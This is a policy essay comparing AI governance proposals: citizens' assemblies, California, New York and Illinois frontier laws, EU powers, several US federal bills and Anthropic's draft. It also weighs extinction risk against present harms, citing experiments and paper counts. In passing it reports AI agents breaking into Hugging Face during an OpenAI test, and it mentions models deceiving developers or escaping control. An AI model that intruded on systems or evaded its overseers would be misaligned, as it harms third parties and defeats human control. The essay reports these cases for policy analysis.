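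Government ownership of nuclear weapons technology did not make President Harry Truman more willing to hold back from building the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against an all-out effort to build one. Truman had the legal power to follow their advice, since the government owned the laboratories and the materials, but in January 1950 he ordered the work to continue. He may have been right that the Soviet Union would build a hydrogen bomb regardless.

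Governments do not always keep their promises to limit themselves. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then developed them on a huge scale in secret laboratories. A capability limit would apply to state and private laboratories alike, but a government that owned a laboratory would also be in charge of enforcing the limit at home. Foreign inspectors would therefore matter even more for state laboratories than for companies.

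Public ownership can be combined with limits on AI development. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti (who founded ControlAI) and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, with member states banning the work everywhere else. The laboratory would end the race among its member states, but it would have no competitor if it went wrong. It would also face the same problem as any treaty if China or the United States stayed out.

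### Citizens' assemblies

Pull The Plug, a British campaign group that describes itself as neither against technology nor anti-AI, wants ordinary people to make the decisions about AI that officials would usually make under public ownership. In *About Us*, the group asks the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and to treat their decisions as binding. If ministers refuse, it promises to set up an assembly itself.

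Organisers select the members of a citizens' assembly by random draw, adjusted to match the population on traits such as age and income. The members hear from experts, discuss the question and vote. Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* advertised a public meeting in London on 5 December 2026, straight after the group's March Against The Machines, about the results of "the UK's first major Citizens' Assembly on AI". The group describes those results as a democratic mandate. British ministers have no legal duty to follow an assembly's results, and how seriously they should take them depends on who chose the members and the experts.

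Britain had already tried the idea on a smaller scale in November 2023, when the People's Panel on AI spent a week following the government's AI Safety Summit and the events around it. The panel's first request was for a global body to govern AI that would include citizens and impartial experts as well as governments (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*). The University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026) called for a permanent citizens' assembly on AI, following a forum of 99 people from different sectors. The forum was not a citizens' assembly, because its participants were stakeholders rather than a random sample of the public.

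There has been little sign of a popular movement for a binding assembly. A petition to Parliament for an assembly, and for the government to enact all its recommendations, closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*. A petition needs 10,000 to get a government response. Petitions that nobody promotes tend to do badly, so the low count is better evidence of the state of the campaign at the time than of what people would think of the idea.

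Citizens' assemblies have had great influence when politicians agreed to act on their recommendations. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion. The government then held a referendum on repealing the constitutional ban, and 66% voted for repeal. In France, Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on almost all of a citizens' convention's climate proposals "without filter", but then weakened or dropped many of them. In Britain, Parliament could repeal even a law that made an assembly's decisions binding.

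An assembly is also a poor way to measure opinion. With 100 members, even a random sample has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a vote of 54 to 46 would not show what most of the country thinks. An assembly is useful because it shows what people conclude after they have had time to learn, which gives a lot of power to whoever picks the speakers. Members would spend the week on surveillance and corporate power if they heard only from the AI Now Institute, or on human extinction if they heard only from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

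A citizens' assembly might be a fair way to establish the "strong public buy-in" that the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence requires before anyone lifts the ban it proposes. But the assembly could also decide against a capability limit, if its members wanted better medicines soon and accepted the risk. Even if a British assembly voted for a ban, it would have no power over a laboratory in California.

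### Surveillance and political capture

People tell AI systems about their illnesses, debts and marriages. A state that ran such a system could learn all of this without asking a company or a court, and could change the system's answers about elections or a war. Private companies can do the same things. Governments can already demand records from them, but usually have to go through the company or a court to get them.

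Laws can separate a public laboratory from the politicians who pay for it. The Public AI Network cites the BBC, which the public funds but ministers do not edit, as an example of infrastructure it admires. Sanders would bar any party from holding more than four of the seven seats on his commission. Such rules work only if the president respects them. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the FTC, although the law said a president could remove them only for specific failings such as neglect of duty. A president who did the same to Sanders' commission would control half the votes in every large AI company in the country.

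Apertus avoids much of the problem because anyone can have a copy. Ticino runs its own copy, so the federal government does not see what the migration office translates. If a future government tampered with a new version, users could keep the old one. Researchers can also inspect how the developers trained the model.

The same openness would be a serious danger in a more capable model. Once people have downloaded a model four million times, nobody can recall it, and anyone with some skill can train away its refusals. This hardly matters for a translation model. If a public laboratory built a system that could help someone make a biological weapon, the laboratory would have to keep the system closed, and the public would then have to trust the officials who controlled it.

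## How the demands compare with existing laws and rival bills

No country has yet banned superintelligence. The laws that cover frontier models mainly make companies publish safety plans and report accidents. Three US states have passed laws of this kind, but Congress has not. In the first week of December 2026, members of Congress published two proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks them as the strongest and most comprehensive so far, though neither would impose the pause or ban that PauseAI and ControlAI want.

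### Three state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. These larger companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report with each new model they release and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers and sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but no state official can use it to stop a release.

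New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed would have barred companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this rule and brought the act closer to California's law.

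Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The audits go beyond California's law, under which companies mostly report on themselves.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports signs of a consensus that frontier developers should write and publish safety frameworks. This is less strict than the licensing of powerful models, which the paper notes OpenAI openly called for in 2023.

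The details of these laws can matter as much as the main duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws generally count an incident as critical only if it causes actual harm. In California, losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the company might not have had to report the attack as a loss of control. It might still have had to report it because the law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

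### Europe's power to restrict a model

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), a fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

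A company does not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so this is not a licensing system. But the Commission can act against a model already on sale, which no official can do under the three state laws.

The EU's powers over models that stay inside a laboratory are less certain. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers tests like OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Commission may soon have to decide whether it does. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

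### Two versions of a federal bill

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from Trahan's office, shows that the draft closely followed California's law. Companies with revenue above $500 million would have to publish a framework. Developers would have to report on each new frontier model and disclose critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger. The draft differed from California's law in its maximum fine, which would be $1 million a day.

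The draft also added private auditors, called independent verification organisations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, would license them. An auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. California leaves the second judgement largely to the company.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends private auditors by arguing that the necessary tests do not exist yet, so the government could not simply run them. It adds that if an auditor found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. But the draft would also protect auditors from lawsuits over losses caused by models they had audited, though an auditor that approved a dangerous model might lose its licence.

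In return for these duties, states would for three years lose the power to enforce laws aimed at the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could override all three state laws on frontier developers.

Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced the main part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, with three sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to committee on 23 July. The new version would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

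The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes the limits on that power. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

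Auditors would judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. Under that definition, someone who expected a model to cure several cancers could accept a substantial chance of disaster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable, would presumably want a fixed limit on the risk.

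The July bill would also let officials raise its 10^26 threshold, but the summary mentions no power to lower it as training methods improve.

Unlike the July bill, Trahan's November revision would leave stronger state laws in force. Hashim and his co-writers call the revision the least prescriptive of the three main bills now before Congress or in draft, because it contains no binding federal safety standards. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, who has not formally joined the new version.

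### Approval before release

The MONITOR Act, which the Californian Democrat Adam Schiff announced on 3 December, would create a licensing system in which companies need approval before releasing an advanced model and independent organisations do the testing. According to Hashim and colleagues, this would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. Schiff had praised the idea of putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

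The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, would have government evaluators test a model before a company used it internally or released it to the public. The model would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block it if it seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. If that liability rule had applied in July, Hugging Face would have had a stronger claim against OpenAI.

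SAFE also comes closest of the three to the campaigns' demand for capability limits. CAISI could make a company accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs it used to develop frontier models, such as computing power. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim thinks would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. These limits would restrict how fast a company could advance but, unlike the ban on superintelligence, would not cap the capabilities it could eventually develop.

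Most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to start, but the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, CAISI could not set most of these limits until September 2028. If algorithms improved at the sixfold annual rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, developers would by then need only about a fifteenth as much training compute to reach the same performance.

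An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require federal testing of some AI models but let companies release them whatever the results. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed it in 2025. Developers would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would also give Congress evidence for a permanent system of oversight.

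Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators pressed for a vote on their AI bill after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on that bill, the Sanders ban or Kennedy's proposal. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that combined a power to block unsafe models with a legal duty of care for AI companies. That draft would have overridden state AI laws. Three months later, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim et al. call a "remarkable shift".

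All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The G20, a group of large economies, advises against regulators specifically for AI, but its principles do not bind Congress. The advice makes sense for a hospital's diagnostic software, which a health regulator already understands. But no existing regulator is clearly responsible for testing a general-purpose model that might help someone build a weapon, so the advice makes less sense there.

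### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

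Outside evaluators would periodically examine companies and their models, and would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. They would have to register with the department but would not need a licence. The companies could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the results, but an evaluator that hoped to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

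The July FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft describe catastrophe in much the same way. The main difference is when the government would have to justify halting a model. Under FRONTIER, the commerce secretary could halt a model first and defend the decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to convince a court first, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. A week of hearings could matter a great deal if the model had already escaped, though it might not if the model was still waiting for release.

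A good reason to involve a court is that a president with the power to halt AI models could use it against a company whose owners had annoyed him, and the company's customers might leave before it won its case. FRONTIER's expiry dates and quick hearings offer some protection, but a company could still lose 45 days.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than FRONTIER and could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. Some safety advocates were "viscerally angry", according to Stanciuc. Anthropic said the draft contained "sensible policies" it had promoted since June, but admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

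### The measures side by side

| Measure | Who is covered | Duty before release | Power to block | Penalty or other consequence | Effect on state law | Limit on capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | None | Up to $1 million for a first violation in California and New York | They are state laws | None |
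| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Notify the Commission, test, reduce risks | Commission can restrict sale | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not relevant | None |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June | Frontier developers, mainly above $500 million in revenue | Framework and report on the model, with outside audits | A court, if an attorney general asks | Up to $1 million a day | Overrides laws on AI development for three years | None |
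| FRONTIER Act, July | Models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for big spenders | Framework and report on the model, with outside audits | Commerce secretary, if catastrophe is imminent | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an order | Overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incidents; the November revision keeps stronger laws | Temporary orders only |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Models above 10^26 operations | Take part in federal testing | Only if the company refuses to take part | At least $1 million a day | No override | None |
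| Anthropic's draft | Frontier developers | Periodic outside evaluation | A court, if catastrophe is imminent | A halt to the model | Overrides some laws | None |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Get approval | Regulator can refuse approval | No legal release without approval | Keeps stronger laws | None fixed in advance |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | Pass government tests | Commerce secretary | Civil penalties, and liability for harm to others | Keeps stronger laws | Regulator can limit the pace of development |
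| Sanders–Casar bill | Models above 10^25 operations, and forbidden systems of any size | Get a charter and approval | Automatic for forbidden systems | Up to 20 years in prison; the company could be dissolved | Applies nationwide | Permanent ban on superintelligence and precursor traits |

### One model under each set of rules

Suppose that in January 2027 a company with annual revenue of $800 million has just finished training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The model has doubled the speed of the company's AI research. The company plans to use it internally for six months and then sell it in the United States and Europe.

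California already requires the company to have a published framework. While the company uses the model only internally, it must send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks it finds in that use. When it releases the model, it must publish a report on it. The company must also register in New York and arrange an independent audit for Illinois in 2028. No official can use these laws to stop the company from using or selling the model. A $1 million fine would equal about 11 hours of the company's revenue.

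The model is 20 times the European Union's threshold, so the company would have to notify the Commission if it planned to sell the model there. The Commission could restrict sales in Europe, and the maximum fine would be $24 million, or 11 days of revenue. But the Commission might have no authority over the six months of internal use, when the model would be speeding up research.

The June draft would require the company to have a licensed auditor judge whether its safeguards were good enough. The July FRONTIER Act probably would not, because it reserves this kind of audit for companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development, measured over three years. At $800 million a year, the company's revenue over three years would total only $2.4 billion.

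The company's other duties under FRONTIER would depend on its AI spending. If it had spent $1 billion over three years, it would have to publish a framework, register with the government and pay for an annual check that it was following the framework. If it had spent less, it would mostly have to publish a report on the model and disclose incidents. At $2 an hour for each chip, and the efficiency assumed earlier, the training run itself would cost about $280 million, so a company that rented its chips and kept its staff small could stay below the $1 billion threshold.

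The commerce secretary could halt the model under FRONTIER, including its internal use, but only after finding an imminent catastrophe of a kind the bill lists. Faster AI research is not on the list, so the secretary would need evidence of something else, such as signs that the model was evading the company's control. If the company defied an order, the maximum daily penalties would add up to its yearly revenue after 80 days. A company with revenue of $60 billion could defy the same order at a cost of about 6% of its revenue, at least until prosecutors charged its executives.

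Anthropic's draft would have a similar result, except that the government would first have to persuade a court. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require the company to submit the model for federal testing before selling it, and the tests might well reveal how much the model speeds up research. But the Energy Department could not block the sale.

MONITOR would require the company to get approval for the sale in July, after the model had spent six months helping to build its successor. Once the 18-month delay had passed, SAFE would require tests before the internal use began. CAISI could then let the company use the model on condition that people chose every large experiment, or that the company limited the number of chips its research agents used.

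Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the company would have broken the law by January, because training the model would have violated the pause on systems above 10^25 operations. The model greatly accelerates AI research, so it would probably also have a precursor trait, and the ban would still apply after the pause ended. Staff could go to prison if a jury decided they had been reckless.

Of these measures, only SAFE and the Sanders–Casar bill would treat a model's ability to speed up AI research as a reason to restrict it. The others mostly require evidence of a more specific danger, or leave the decision to whoever approves the release. Those most worried about recursive self-improvement expect the danger to build up inside a laboratory before anyone outside sees a product, when most of these laws and bills do little.

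### Steps or substitutes

Campaigners disagree about whether to support laws that fall well short of what they want. They often judge a bill more by what it prevents other governments from doing than by how much it requires.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed it for the same reason. "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts," he said in a statement carried by ArcaMax. Steinhauser later found the Sanders–Casar bill too strong, so he does not simply favor the toughest law available.

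The July version, which narrowed the override, attracted more support. The Alliance for a Better Future called it "a serious step forward", according to Capitol Releases. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praised it for relying on a competitive market of auditors. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, thought it unusually promising, partly because it would generally leave states free to regulate how people use AI.

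People who accept weaker laws as steps toward stronger ones can point to what has happened since SB 53. That California law required companies to publish safety plans, New York then shortened the deadline for reporting incidents, and Illinois added audits. In Congress, a draft that would have overridden state laws was followed within six months by bills that would not. The sponsors of SAFE call their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But a draft is much easier to strengthen than an enacted law. The Hugging Face attack and the November election also happened in those six months, and either may have done more to change Congress than the earlier drafts did.

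A weaker law can also create the staff and knowledge that a stronger one would need. To enforce a pause, inspectors would have to know which companies were training large models and understand what those models could do. SAFE's evaluators would learn this by working inside the laboratories. Even a group that wants a permanent ban has some reason to want evaluators trained before the ban begins.

The opposing argument is that a weak law can reduce public pressure for a strong one. Politicians can tell voters they have dealt with AI, and companies can cite their compliance whenever something goes wrong. Hashim feared that Anthropic's bill would prevent stronger regulation when Congress seemed unusually willing to act. The AI Now Institute has made the same complaint about disclosure laws that stop states from going further. A licence could also make stronger rules less likely, because a government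 that has approved a model shares the blame if it turns out to be dangerous, and officials may be slow to admit a mistake.

Hashim accepts some partial measures, and called the December bills imperfect but "an immensely positive sign". This is consistent with his opposition to Anthropic's draft, because the December bills would give the federal government new powers while leaving states free to go further.

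In 2003 California passed a law against most unsolicited commercial email. Before it took effect, Congress overrode most of it with the weaker CAN-SPAM Act, which still lets companies nationwide send such email until the recipient asks them to stop.

Drug regulation developed differently. In 1906 Congress banned mislabelled medicines but did not make companies show that their products were safe. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. Federal inspectors could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. The 1906 law was a useful step because it had created inspectors who could track the bottles down. But Congress did not require companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug until 1938, 32 years after the first law and a year after the deaths.

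People who think superintelligence may be a few years away see little value in a step that takes decades. They might accept a weak law more readily if it forced Congress to revisit the subject. The June draft's override of state laws would have expired after three years, which would have given companies a reason to ask for a new federal law. The July bill's summary includes no such expiry date. The bill would also have made its emergency orders the only way federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. If those orders had proved too narrow, officials would have had to wait for Congress to change the law.

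## Extinction and present harms: how the groups weigh them

Campaigners deciding whether to support a weak law must also decide which harms it should address first. A law that makes companies prepare for catastrophes may do nothing to help a woman when a biased program rejects her job application. The groups disagree about whether extinction or present harms should take priority, and some think talk of extinction mostly helps the AI companies.

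### Four positions

PauseAI puts extinction ahead of present harms. Joseph Miller, who directs its British branch, said in September 2026 that putting the chance of extinction without a pause at 10% was "somewhat optimistic" (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). Laiba Rehman, a volunteer whom Huck interviewed, has put her astrophysics degree on hold because she thinks AI could wipe out humanity within two years. If that happened, a discrimination law that took three years to pass would come too late to help anyone.

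Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute made the general argument in 2023, saying that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which Mírian Silva wrote with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society, quotes and criticises the remark. Tegmark is right that extinction would be worse than any other harm, but it doesn't follow that a campaigner can do the most good by working on it. A campaigner with a free week might have a fair chance of persuading a school not to buy bad software, but almost no chance of bringing about a treaty with China.

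*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known statement for putting present harms first. It objects to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, which cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. According to Silva, that paper led Google to fire Timnit Gebru, one of its co-authors. The statement says that AI's harms are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. It calls on regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. Margaret Mitchell, one of the statement's four co-authors, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

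Researchers cited in the letter calling for an AI pause agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that it drew attention to "imagined" digital minds, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The word "imagined" is now harder to defend, because AI agents have since broken into companies that nobody told them to attack. The researchers' point about responsibility has held up better, since OpenAI's staff designed the test that led to the Hugging Face attack and lowered the models' safeguards for it.

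Other campaigners refuse to choose because they think both kinds of harm have the same cause. In their view, unaccountable companies racing each other will mistreat people now and may lose control of a superintelligence later. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) links the harms differently, arguing that AI already in use can make other existential risks worse. For example, if AI-generated lies led people to distrust every official announcement, a government would find it harder to contain a pandemic.

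But harms with the same cause may need different remedies. Silva cites a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. Researchers exposed the problem in 2019, years before GPT-4, and a pause on frontier models would not have stopped the algorithm's use.

A fourth group of critics regards talk of extinction as industry promotion. In May 2023 more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Goudarzi (2023) reported that the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Such a warning makes the product sound powerful and can lead politicians to think they need its makers' advice. Mitchell said the earlier pause letter promoted a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute. Reuters noted that the Musk Foundation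 was a major donor to the institute, and Elon Musk announced his own AI company that July.

A warning that AI could kill everyone suits companies such as OpenAI very well if the conclusion is that careful companies should build it, but they would lose their main business if the conclusion is that nobody should. The charge that such warnings are promotion therefore fits some of the executives who signed in 2023 much better than it fits PauseAI. The charge is also irrelevant to whether the danger is real, since people can profit from a true warning.

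### The distraction argument

Many who put present harms first also think that talk of extinction does damage. Their argument has four premises:

1. The public, lawmakers and donors have limited attention and money for AI.
2. Talk of extinction takes some that would otherwise have gone to present harms.
3. People therefore get less protection from present harms.
4. AI companies gain, because laws against present harms would cost them money now.

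The first three premises are enough to show that talk of extinction does damage, and the fourth explains why companies might encourage it. The second is the hardest to establish because, even if attention is limited, coverage of extinction need not displace coverage of other AI harms. A newspaper that puts extinction on its front page may have dropped a story about house prices rather than one about biased software.

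Nature made a version of the argument in a 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes it as calling extinction narratives "not constructive". The editors also thought these narratives encouraged countries to race and let a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute and colleagues reconstruct the argument and find it largely unsupported. They accept that investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings of existential risk. They add that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates by playing risks down. They concede that some choices involve a trade-off. For instance, a laboratory worried about bias might pay to clean up its training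 data, which one worried about extinction might consider useless.

### Testing it on the public

The main experimental test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

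In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, three groups each read five news headlines with short opening texts. One group's headlines were about existential risks, another's about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter.

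The table shows how many points the extinction headlines added to the average rating, compared with the control group. A dagger marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. A dash means the experiment has no reported result for that rating.

| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 † | – | +0.25 † |
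| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 † | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about extinction made people more worried about it but did not consistently reduce their other worries. In the first experiment, they also became more worried about immediate harms. In the third experiment, participants in every group rated AI as more able and more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

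The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which only just missed the usual standard for significance after the correction. If it were real, it would be evidence of distraction. The third experiment had more participants and found a small rise. Its reported figures imply that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely, at least among Americans, but it included no Britons, who made up half of the participants in the second.

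These results count against the second premise as a claim about individual readers. They are much weaker evidence about the first, because a participant could rate both extinction and discrimination nine out of ten, while a lawmaker with time for one bill has to choose. The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines, not to months of coverage like that after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in 2026. They did not test whether lawmakers or donors neglect present harms, or whether companies gain.

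*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's findings with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Both could be right, since officials can overlook a problem that the public still cares about.

### Testing it on researchers

*Whose Safety?*, published in November 2026, has the best data on one such institution, academic computer science. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total, overtaking papers on AI ethics, which stayed between 5% and 7%.

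About 78% of the ethics papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 11% of the safety papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. More than half of the papers focused on race appeared at three ethics conferences that published 2.5% of all the papers. Silva and Oduro conclude that the field decides what counts as a catastrophe by who is harmed rather than how severely.

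Some of this follows from their definitions. They classified most work on social bias as ethics, so safety papers were bound to contain less of it. They acknowledge this, and they also checked the vocabulary of every race-focused paper, regardless of field. Only three of the 254 described racial harm in safety terms, which is good evidence that safety researchers neglect it.

The paper counts are weaker evidence that safety research took anything away from ethics research. The number of ethics papers almost quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213, and the number focused on race rose from 17 to 69. Together, safety and ethics grew from about 5% of all papers to about 12%, so the share on all other topics fell. Someone who now studies how to stop chatbots giving dangerous answers might otherwise have worked on faster image recognition. Ethics might still have grown more without the competition, but nobody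 can tell from the totals.

Little of the new safety research was about catastrophe. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers dealt mainly with scheming by AI systems, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or methods of controlling untrustworthy AI. Most papers were about understanding models' inner workings, attacking their safeguards or training them to behave. If talk of extinction drew these researchers to the field, much of their work may be useful to people with no interest in extinction.

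### Lawmakers and money

Silva and Oduro have stronger evidence of neglect in the safety policies that frontier companies publish. Most of these policies set limits for weapons, hacking and loss of control but none for racial discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. The AI Now Institute made the same complaint about how companies carried out their 2023 promises to the White House. A company that can choose which risks to work on has a reason to prefer hypothetical ones, as the fourth premise suggests.

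The evidence on lawmakers is mixed. Swoboda and colleagues pointed out that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. That example is now out of date, because California passed a law on catastrophic risk the following year, and New York and Illinois followed. The main bills now before Congress are also about frontier models. California's definition of a catastrophe requires mass casualties or enormous damage, so it would exclude a program that unfairly turned down thousands of prospective tenants.

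A new law on AI catastrophes leaves existing discrimination laws in place. Where protections from present harms have weakened, other pressures explain it better than concern about extinction does. Colorado weakened its law on AI discrimination under pressure from businesses and lawsuits, and the European Commission proposed delaying its rules for hiring software, citing simplification. Neither Colorado nor Commission officials said they needed the time to work on superintelligence.

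Nobody has shown how much money extinction talk has diverted. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis that found continued funding for AI ethics organisations, which is somewhat reassuring. A better test would track what particular donors stopped funding when they began to pay for work on extinction. A donor who switched from research on biased policing to superintelligence would support the argument that extinction talk diverts money from present AI harms, but a donor who switched from malaria nets would not, though that switch could still hurt people at risk of malaria.

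### A declaration that ranks nothing

If campaigners are arguing partly about attention, they can try to end the argument by sharing a platform. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is the broadest attempt so far. It is dated 26–28 January 2026, in New Orleans, and its backers announced it in March. They included conservatives, progressives, unions and faith groups, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed. The declaration's website now lists more than 900 people and 313 organisations.

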